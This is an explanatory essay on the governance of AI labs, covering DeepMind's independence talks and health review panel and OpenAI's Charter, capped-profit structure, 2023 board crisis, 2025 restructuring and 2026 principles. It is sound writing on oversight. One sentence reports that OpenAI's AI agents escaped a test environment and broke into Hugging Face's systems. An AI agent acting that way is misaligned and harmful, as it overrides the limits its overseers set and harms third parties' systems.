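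In 2016 the two sides reached a term sheet, a short outline of a deal that precedes a binding contract. The plan was then reversed, and DeepMind stayed where it was. The founders kept looking for a suitable structure, including a "global interest company", which would serve people in general and not only its shareholders. They also looked for funding from outside Google, which would have made a threat to leave more believable, since the lab relied on Google for its salaries and computers. The two sides discussed further terms in 2018, but these didn't lead to a separation either.

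DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. Parmy Olson broke the news in The Wall Street Journal the next month. According to Olson's sources, the founders had suggested giving DeepMind the same legal structure as a non-profit, because they thought such powerful AI "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity". Google answered that this made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind.

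Google had a reasonable financial argument for keeping control. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, more than the £400 million Google reportedly paid for it, and Google's executives had repeatedly said that Google's future lay in AI. Few owners would keep covering such large losses while giving up control of technology they expected to depend on. But Google had known since 2014 that DeepMind's founders wanted limits on its control, and had bought the company anyway.

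The two sides may also have been arguing about different things. The founders wanted to restrict what any single company could do with AGI, but they proposed to do so through corporate independence, which would also have affected budgets and products. Google could refuse that for commercial reasons without taking a position on safety. An outside veto over a short list of uses would have required Google to give up much less, and a refusal would have been better evidence of its intentions.

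After the talks ended, an internal Google body called the Advanced Technology Review Council was to oversee DeepMind's work. Olson described it as "staffed mostly by senior Google executives". Such a council can't protect anyone from a decision that Google's leaders have already made, since many of those leaders sit on it, but it can stop a project, and its members know much more about the company than outsiders do. Olson didn't say in her report what had become of the 2014 ethics board. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge only that the lab had explored different structures over the years and had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

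Hassabis now thinks a governance board would probably have failed in a crisis anyway. His view was never tested, because no board with these powers ever met.

### The Royal Free patient data

DeepMind's health work is a better test of what outsiders can do, because the company did appoint reviewers and they published their findings. The case that occupied them most involved an app called Streams and began before they were appointed.

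Acute kidney injury is sudden damage to the kidneys. It affects 13–18% of people admitted to hospital and can kill, but it has few early symptoms. Doctors detect it with blood tests, so they have to keep checking whether the results are back. Streams sent alerts to their phones, using a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula and no AI.

Clinicians at the Royal Free, an NHS trust in London, approached DeepMind, and the two began working together in July 2015. On 30 September the trust signed an agreement with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. In October and November the trust transferred five years of identifiable records on about 1.6 million patients so that DeepMind could test the app. Most of these patients probably did not know that a Google company held their records.

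The public found out from New Scientist in April 2016, and the campaign group medConfidential complained to the authorities that June. In November the trust replaced the original agreement with a stricter one, this time with DeepMind itself. In February 2017 the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, said the trust had shared the data on an "inappropriate legal basis", according to medConfidential's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017).

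The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Its announcement, *Royal Free* (2017), listed several shortcomings, including that the trust had not adequately told patients that the test would use their data. medConfidential counted breaches of four of the act's principles. The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking to change its practices.

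The ruling was against the hospital because the Royal Free was the data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. DeepMind was the data processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions, so most of the legal duties fell on the Royal Free. DeepMind nevertheless admitted that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and people's fears about a big technology company in medicine. It said it had thought too much about what doctors wanted and too little about its accountability to patients, and that it needed "to do better".

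The law firm Linklaters later audited the Royal Free's use of Streams and found it lawful, but recommended further improvements. By then the trust had a better contract, and DeepMind was routinely publishing its agreements with hospitals. Journalists, campaigners and a regulator with legal powers, all of whom could act without DeepMind's permission, had contributed to these changes.

### The Independent Review Panel

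DeepMind announced its Independent Review Panel when it founded DeepMind Health in February 2016, two months before the New Scientist article. Suleyman wrote that DeepMind needed people "to yell at us", and he chose the nine members himself. He hadn't worked with any of them, and many had never met him. They included a venture capitalist, several senior figures in medicine, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, whom the others elected as chair.

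The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had unusually generous terms, which it described in its first annual report (2017). Members signed no secrecy agreements and could speak to the press whenever they liked. They set their own agenda, had their own secretariat, and could hire any expert without asking DeepMind. Their only obligation was to publish a report each year. DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 for its first year and agreed to raise the budget after it spent £59,315. The members worked unpaid. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society, quoted by the Science Media Centre, urged other companies that work with sensitive data to copy the arrangement.

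The panel used this freedom to commission investigations. A security firm tested the app, its connections to other systems and the data centre, and found eleven vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium severity. Ergonomics specialists found that clinicians couldn't operate the screen in surgical gloves, and thought that a button labelled "Will you see this person?" could be ambiguous. Other experts examined whether the projects would help patients. The panel criticised DeepMind for doing too little to explain to the public its links with Google.

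DeepMind acted on much of this. The second report, by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), recorded that DeepMind had dealt with the security problems, replaced the ambiguous button with three clearer options and appointed someone with long NHS experience to oversee its handling of data. It had also started a user group of more than 50 patients and carers. The panel said public engagement had changed most radically, although DeepMind had still not properly explained its relationship with Google. So outsiders who can only advise sometimes change what a company does, at least when the changes are inexpensive and the company wants to make them.

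The panel was less useful on the Royal Free data. It asked Peter Wainman, a lawyer at Mills & Reeve, whether DeepMind had broken the law. Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor, and found no evidence that it had broken its contracts or breached confidence. The panel then declined to comment further on data protection, because any failings were legally the hospital's and it had no role in reviewing the hospital. This was correct, and the ICO agreed that DeepMind was a processor. But patients were complaining that someone had passed on their records without telling them, and the panel couldn't answer that complaint because it could review only one of the two organisations involved. The panel's report appeared two days after the ICO's ruling.

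After a briefing for journalists, Quartz also wrote that the panel's members didn't seem entirely sure how DeepMind applied AI to health data, despite their special access to its systems and staff. Part-time members with other jobs were always likely to have this difficulty, and the panel itself said the workload was not sustainable without pay.

In its second year the panel and DeepMind changed the rules:

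| Subject | First year | Rules agreed by June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | None | £6,157 a year, with more for the chair |
| Term | One year | One year at first, up to a suggested three, with a possible extension |
| Choosing members | Suleyman chose them personally | The chair and a DeepMind representative nominate; DeepMind's head of applied AI decides |
| Publishing outside the annual report | At any time | After at least five working days' notice to DeepMind |

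Most of these changes were sensible. The panel had asked for pay, and a notice period gives a company a fair chance to correct mistakes. But DeepMind still had the final say over who reviewed it and still paid for the reviews.

Much of what DeepMind Health had promised went beyond what the law required, so it wasn't legally enforceable. In its 2018 report, the panel also asked how far the unit could protect itself if Alphabet told it to do something it had promised not to do, how much a new chief executive could change, and "Could this all be ended?" The panel had no power to settle these questions, but it recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

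One of these commitments, the promise on DeepMind Health's website that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", was already causing trouble because a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. The panel thought this could be perfectly secure, since many large companies use the same service. But it worried that people would reasonably read the promise as ruling out any use of Google's cloud, and asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what "connected" meant.

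DeepMind replied warmly. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, wrote that "pioneering technology should be matched with pioneering oversight".

### Google takes over the health team

The panel got its answer five months later, on 13 November 2018, when Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They called the move a major milestone and wrote that it would let the app help millions of patients around the world. The research on eye disease and breast cancer stayed with DeepMind.

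The move ended the panel. A DeepMind spokesperson, quoted by MacSurfer, said the panel had been "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and was unlikely to suit a global effort. Nine people in Britain couldn't easily have overseen hospital software worldwide, but a global business could have had a bigger panel. Medical Device Network later reported that Google had announced no plan to create a similar panel or to publish its NHS contracts as DeepMind had done.

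According to Techzine, which cited The Wall Street Journal, the panel and DeepMind had also disagreed about access to information on research and products, how binding the panel's recommendations were, and how independent DeepMind was from Google. The disagreement over access is surprising, because both annual reports praised DeepMind's openness. Perhaps relations worsened after June 2018, or perhaps members were franker with a journalist than in a report that DeepMind had paid for.

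People disagreed about whether DeepMind had broken a promise. Huppert, who had by then left the panel, was confident that Google would handle the data properly because the hospitals kept strict control of it. Julia Powles, a researcher at New York University who had long criticised the project, thought DeepMind had spent two years promising that this would never happen. She told the press that such a promise was "meaningless without a contractual back-up", according to a report reproduced in BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*.

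They were partly talking about different promises. Huppert meant the limits that the hospitals' contracts set on how anyone could use the records. Powles meant the public assurance that DeepMind would keep health data apart from Google. As Sam Smith of medConfidential pointed out to The Verge (2018), DeepMind had insisted that it wouldn't give data to Google, but that assurance didn't cover Alphabet giving the whole of DeepMind Health to Google.

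The hospitals did have some power. Google had to renegotiate their contracts before it could take over, and one of the six trusts involved, Yeovil, decided not to transfer. IT Pro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* (2018) quotes its reason, which was that it didn't need Streams at the time. Although this wasn't an ethical protest, Google had to accept the refusal because Yeovil, unlike the panel, was a party to a contract and had something Google wanted.

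### Google's external advisory council

Google announced its own outside panel, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on 26 March 2019, four months after DeepMind said it would hand over the health team. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and advise on difficult questions under Google's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness. The council couldn't have stopped a project, and it had a far wider subject than the health panel and much less time.

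The members never got that far. Google employees launched a public campaign against one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, mainly over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. The South China Morning Post reported a second objection, to a drone company executive whose presence revived worries about military work. The year before, staff protests had made Google give up Project Maven, a military contract to analyse drone footage.

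Another member resigned. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson stayed on but made things worse by publicly saying of an unnamed colleague on the council, "I know worse about one of the other people" (IT Pro, *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*). On 4 April Google closed the council. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google ends controversial AI advisory board* (2019), the company wrote that the council couldn't function as intended "in the current environment", that it was going back to the drawing board, and that it would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

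Google had a reasonable case for inviting a conservative, since its products affect people of every political opinion and a council whose members all agreed with its staff would have been poor at warning it about what everyone else thought. The employees' objection was also reasonable, because the council was going to advise on whether AI treated minorities fairly, and they didn't believe that someone with James's views would take the question seriously. Google had no good way to settle the dispute. Because it had picked all the members itself, an objection to a member was also an objection to Google, and the only quick remedy was to remove the person or close the council.

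The health panel avoided this problem partly by luck, because none of its members was as controversial, and partly by design. Its members elected their own chair, published their interests and wrote their own rules. By the time anyone had reason to attack them, they had published a report they could cite in their defence.

### Outsiders with their own ends

Google complains that outside overseers pursue their own ends. Its best example is Musk, who took part in a discussion about overseeing DeepMind and within months was helping to run a competitor. No company would willingly discuss its plans again with someone who had done that.

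The health panel also gives the complaint some support, though of a milder kind. In 2018 it wrote twelve principles by which it meant to judge DeepMind Health every year. Several were about patients and data, but others required the company to obey the spirit of tax law, avoid excessive profits from the public sector, help competitors enter the market and pay a living wage. An executive might fairly have questioned why a panel on hospital software was concerned with Google's taxes. The panel said openly that it wanted other companies to raise their standards too, so it did have aims beyond DeepMind.

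But criticism was the panel's job. DeepMind had given it a completely open brief and had agreed to be judged by the twelve principles. Suleyman had looked for people who "could be angry and critical", and the panel wrote that if the public saw its members as "uncritical cheerleaders" they would have failed. Its questions about profits and ownership, which sounded most like a private agenda, also turned out to matter. The panel asked them because it suspected that Alphabet's interests might one day override DeepMind's promises, and Alphabet moved the team before the end of the year.

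Musk's case is different because he had a conflict of interest, which is much more serious than a disagreement. Courts and company boards routinely handle such conflicts by making people declare their interests and excluding those who stand to gain. The health panel made its members declare their interests from the start. Executives also have interests, including shares whose value depends on products shipping on time. If having an interest disqualified people from oversight, the executives on Google's Advanced Technology Review Council would be disqualified too.

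Google closed both panels without trying a version of either with better-defined powers. A company can reasonably refuse outsiders unlimited access, because it has trade secrets to protect and a panel that leaks them or delays everything will not last. But those are reasons to define a panel's powers carefully rather than do without one.

### Hassabis steps back

After 2021, DeepMind's independence from Google depended mostly on Hassabis. He had founded the lab, and in 2024 he shared a Nobel Prize for its work on predicting protein structures. His departure would have badly damaged Google. When he gave up daily control on 5 August 2026, Alphabet's shares fell about 5%, although news that Jeff Dean was leaving came out at the same time.

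There are two accounts of why he did it. *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, quotes Hassabis telling staff that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". He also planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. This fits the account in *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* (Constantin, 2026) that Hassabis had gradually been handing Gemini, Google's main AI model, to Koray Kavukcuoglu over the previous year.

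The other account is about performance. Hassabis had demanded and won more control after a Google image generator embarrassed the company in 2024. By the summer of 2026, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) suggested that executives at Google's headquarters had lost patience and wanted tighter control of the lab. An engineer there said Google usually reorganises when something underperforms.

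Both accounts may be partly true, but which is truer hardly matters for oversight. Kavukcuoglu now runs model development, research and the Gemini app. Researchers at the lab who want to delay a model they think is unsafe will be asking the person responsible for releasing it, who reports directly to Pichai. Hassabis used to be in much the same position, but he could annoy Pichai at less risk than most people. Pichai says that Hassabis, as chair, will concentrate on the future of AGI and scientific discovery and stay "closely connected" to the lab's teams. In his public announcement, Pichai didn't mention a veto or any other formal power for him.

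Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. Nolan reports Dean's explanation that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't purely in its financial interest. DeepMind's founders had made a similar argument to Google for years. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop, so it is evidently willing to back a company with a public purpose written into its legal form. It may find this easier with a new company than with a lab it already owns and relies on, and Discovery Loop will still depend on Alphabet to supply its computing power.

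In 2018 the health panel asked how much a new chief executive could change, and that question now applies to all of Google DeepMind. If the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement exists and still applies, it binds Google no matter who runs the lab, which would answer part of the question. Google could settle this by publishing the agreement.

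## OpenAI's Charter and its non-profit control

DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for independence, but OpenAI had no owner, so its founders could write independence into its governing documents. In December 2015 they set it up as a non-profit corporation in Delaware, which meant that it had no shareholders and its directors owed their duties to its stated purpose. If a lab can bind itself through its governing documents, OpenAI had an unusually good chance of doing so.

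OpenAI had to describe its purpose every year on its tax return. Willison (2026) collected the wording in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. In the return for 2016, OpenAI said it wanted to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to share its plans and capabilities openly.

It was less clear who could hold OpenAI to this. In Delaware, the attorney general, an elected state official, represents the people a non-profit exists to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

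### The Charter, clause by clause

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI tried to turn this purpose into rules of conduct. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It also said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build beneficial AGI, a statement very few companies would make about their main product. The Charter then lists four commitments.

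The Charter's first commitment is to broadly shared benefit. OpenAI promised to use any influence it had over AGI for the good of all, and to avoid uses that harm people or "unduly concentrate power". It added that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests before your own. Courts regularly enforce such duties, but usually ones owed to a client or company whose interests they can identify. People disagree about what is in humanity's interest, so in practice OpenAI's directors would decide.

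In the Charter's section on long-term safety, OpenAI committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting other labs to adopt it. It also promised in that section to stop competing with a rival, as discussed below. In the section on technical leadership, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because safety advocacy alone wouldn't be enough.

These two clauses are in tension, because OpenAI feared a race to AGI but also promised to stay near the front of it. There is a decent argument for staying near the front, since a lab with weak models has less to study and fewer people listen to it. But the same argument applies equally to every other lab, and if they all accept it, the race gets faster.

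The last clause is about cooperation with other research and policy institutions. In it, OpenAI stated that it was publishing most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. That is more a forecast than a promise, and OpenAI could publish a lot or very little without breaking it.

### The promise to stop and assist

The stop-and-assist clause is the most specific commitment in the Charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

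OpenAI did not name anyone to judge whether this had happened. Presumably the non-profit's board would, and it would have to decide that the other project had good values, took safety seriously, was close to AGI and was ahead of OpenAI. A board that didn't want to stop competing would need to reject only one of these.

The numerical trigger helps little because it is a probability, which nobody can observe. Whether or not AGI arrived within two years, forecasts of 40% and 60% could both have been reasonable. The best evidence for either figure would be a rival's unpublished results and secret plans for computing power, so OpenAI would need the rival's cooperation to judge whether the trigger had been met.

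Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal campaigners who opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, cites a recent interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system he would call AGI. If he is right, a rival with models about as good as OpenAI's should be well inside the Charter's two-year window. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate. But OpenAI could answer that Anthropic isn't ahead, or that the two companies' values differ, and no outsider could prove it wrong.

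It is also unclear what assisting would involve. OpenAI came closest to explaining this in March 2019, when it wrote that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got nothing. The other organisation would have to agree to the merger, and competition authorities might object.

Outsiders could check whether OpenAI has prepared to act on the clause. The company could say who would make the decision, whether anyone keeps a forecast of rivals' progress, and whether it has ever discussed terms with another lab. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the clause and to describe its preparations, noting that the company had given little public sign of how it regards the obligation.

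### GPT-2 and the line on publishing

On 14 February 2019, less than a year after publishing the Charter, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and could write a page or more of fairly coherent prose. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) quoted the Charter's forecast about publishing and said that OpenAI would release only a much smaller version. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online.

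OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew some researchers could reproduce the model, and mainly hoped to give the field time to discuss what research to publish.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described academics who worked on language as reacting largely negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, told VentureBeat that the decision would hurt students and researchers with the fewest resources and do little to stop malicious people from copying the work. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, supported the decision. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to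 make, and that AI research could progress sustainably only if labs considered how people might misuse what they released.

OpenAI then released the model in steps. The February version had 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November. In its original announcement, OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months. MIT Technology Review dates the term "staged release" to May.

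Between releases, outside partners studied the models. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although some of the samples were hand-picked. OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, which supports Anandkumar's objection. But Hugging Face and a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had similarly held back their own large models, so OpenAI's example did influence other labs.

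By November the extra risk of releasing the full model looked small. Readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version. Another partner, a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

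Altman now calls the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but credits the episode with teaching OpenAI to release its systems gradually and learn from each release. That seems fair, since the harm OpenAI feared didn't occur, other researchers waited nine months at most, and OpenAI published what it learned. The case is weaker evidence of whether the Charter could restrain OpenAI, because in 2019 the lab had no product to sell. From 2020 it sold access to GPT-3, its next model, but kept the model itself private. The same line in the Charter also covered that decision, although by then secrecy protected OpenAI's income as well.

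### The capped-profit company

Donations couldn't cover OpenAI's plans, so in March 2019 it announced that it had created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it would need to invest in computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019).

The new company capped its investors' returns. The first-round cap was 100 times the original investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that July, was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019).

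The cap on investors' returns, at 100 times their investment, was too high to affect an ordinary successful company. It was meant for the case where OpenAI built AGI and earned more than any company ever had. The non-profit would then collect most of the money on everyone's behalf, which made the cap the main financial mechanism behind the Charter's promise of broad benefit.

The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. Investors and employees signed documents that began with a warning, in a large purple box, that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if that meant losing some or all of their stake.

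These papers gave the Charter some legal force, because an investor who had signed them would find it hard to sue OpenAI for putting safety before profit. But they didn't give anyone outside OpenAI a right to sue if it put profit before safety. OpenAI had also written that it might update the structure "as the world changes". Irpan (2020) asked in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* how anyone could know that the 100x cap wouldn't become 1,000x, and what would stop OpenAI from moving further towards being an ordinary for-profit company. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the cap would rise.

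### Five days in November 2023

The non-profit board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public no examples. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

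In their letter, the employees complained that the board had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The purple box gave the directors some support, since everyone who held a stake had signed a paper accepting that they might lose all of it for the sake of the mission. But those papers didn't oblige employees to stay. OpenAI's value lay in its staff and its access to Microsoft's computers, and the non-profit could lose control of both in a weekend. Many of the employees also expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

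A board like this one might still work. The directors acted suddenly and wouldn't explain their decision, which made it easy for staff to side with Altman. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. If so, nobody has yet seen what would happen if a board dismissed a chief executive over a clear danger and published its evidence. That board would have a better chance of making its decision hold, though the staff could still leave.

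### What the non-profit kept in 2025

In September 2024 the press reported that Altman planned to end the non-profit board's control of the company. OpenAI argued that it "must" restructure so that the company's success could leave the non-profit well funded, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Investors were also pressing for the change. The $6.6 billion OpenAI raised that autumn would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional business without profit caps.

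The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and OpenAI changed the plan so that the non-profit would stay in charge. In October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, with no limit on what investors could earn. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%.

In return for not objecting, the two states obtained about twenty commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these, among others:

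- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission.
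- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to such a change or to a change of control.
- The company must publish the Charter, and report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission.

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has a 26% stake in the company but still chooses all of its directors. Ebrahim, in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, wrote that the non-profit had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, but this treats its financial stake as its voting power. However, the Foundation's control lasts only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its board can decide to give up. All but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they were mostly supervising themselves. OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who would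 serve only the Foundation, and by September 2026 it hadn't done so.

The financial exchange is harder to judge. The Foundation holds shares worth close to $200 billion and can begin spending some of that now, instead of waiting for profits that might never reach the cap. But it lost its claim to nearly everything OpenAI might earn in the extreme case the cap was meant for. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original plan.

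Some evidence suggests that the safety committee does its job. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at a trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay models twice, that its requests for information had caused other delays, and that the company hadn't resisted. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The public doesn't know whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the non-profit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that ensures safety.

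OpenAI's non-profit kept control in 2025 because two state attorneys general had legal power over charities and were willing to use it. They had that power over OpenAI only because its founders had set it up as a charity in 2015. If OpenAI had started as an ordinary company, even one with a well-written charter, the attorneys general would have had much less basis to intervene.

### Anthropic's trust

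Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, were among the OpenAI staff who left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Like OpenAI, they needed to raise billions without letting investors decide everything, but they made Anthropic a public benefit corporation from the start, so it never had to convert a charity into a business.

In 2023 Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who would gradually gain the right to choose most of the company's directors. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so they don't get richer when it does, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends almost entirely on OpenAI's share price. But a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, and no attorney general negotiated its terms. The trustees have also never had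 to remove a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep, which OpenAI's board tried and failed to do.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding purpose in court. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He argued that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had betrayed a charity by turning it into a business. OpenAI's other founders replied that Musk had known about the plans all along.

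On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict. As Fortune (2026) reported, the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its non-profit purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

Musk had three years to sue, and the Daily Journal reports that the two sides disagreed about when that period began. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk said the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he hadn't known of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and the profit caps were removed. When an organisation changes in small steps, a donor has little to complain about at the first step but may be out of time by the last. Musk was also not an ideal representative of humanity's interests, because he ran a competing AI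 company.

### Changes to the mission statement

OpenAI's tax returns show the same gradual change. In 2018 it dropped the sentence about openly sharing its plans. In 2022 it added the word "safely", making its mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". In the return for 2024, which became public in November 2025, it cut the statement to one sentence, that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. This removed every mention of safety and the promise to be free of any need for financial return.

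Only two of the earlier filings, for 2022 and 2023, included the word "safely", although the others mentioned "safe" AI in some form. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrongly wrote that the word had been in all of them. The short mission statement repeats the mission in the 2018 Charter almost word for word. OpenAI's explanation was that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

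Ebrahim thinks the deletion will make it harder to hold the two boards accountable for safety. This concern has some merit, since directors must now decide safety questions by considering only a mission that doesn't mention safety. But it is hard to see how AGI could benefit all of humanity without being reasonably safe, and the agreement with California explicitly mentions safety. Removing the line about financial return matters more, because that line described a real restriction that OpenAI no longer accepts.

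### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote about them in the first person plural and didn't mention the Charter.

| Subject | Charter, 2018 | Principles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing power | Avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power | Give everyone access to AI, and make key decisions about it democratically |
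| Main duty | A "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity | No fiduciary duty mentioned |
| Safety | Research to make AGI safe, and its adoption by other labs | Technical research, gradual release, and defences across society |
| A rival close to AGI | Stop competing and start assisting | Expect periods of working with governments and other AGI projects before going further |
| OpenAI's own growth | Stay at the cutting edge in order to have influence | Build huge amounts of computing so that everyone can prosper |
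| Changing the text | No procedure | Update positions, and be open about when, how and why |

heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noticed a shift from the long-term risks of AGI to present questions of power and economics. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, with the stop-and-assist clause intact, and it has more legal support than it had in 2018. OpenAI can't easily take it down, because its agreement with California requires the company to publish it, and neither side can end that agreement without the other's consent. Delaware's conditions also require the company to use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission.

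In daily use, the April principles seem to have replaced the Charter. When OpenAI (2026) set out its public policy agenda in June, it wrote that "five core principles" guide its work and listed the ones from April. OpenAI hasn't explained which document prevails if they conflict. It also has some room to change the Charter. The Foundation has to notify California before it approves a new mission, but the agreement doesn't require any notice of an amendment to the Charter, and lawyers could dispute whether the duty to publish the Charter covers only the 2018 wording.

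Altman's reasons for the new principles are that the future is very unpredictable, that OpenAI must be ready to change its mind as it learns, and that it is now "a much larger force in the world" and owes people an account of how it operates. He also fears a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. These reasons are sensible, but they don't explain why the promise to help a rival is missing, although Altman commits in the same text to being open about such changes. The Decoder read the principle of adaptability as reserving the right to change course.

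### The proposal for shared limits

Seven months later, OpenAI returned to the subject of racing in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. Altman and Brockman wrote that superintelligence should be limited in how capable it becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable themselves, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and that every leading lab should be willing to say the same.

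They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure a week earlier and published the company's own scores. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

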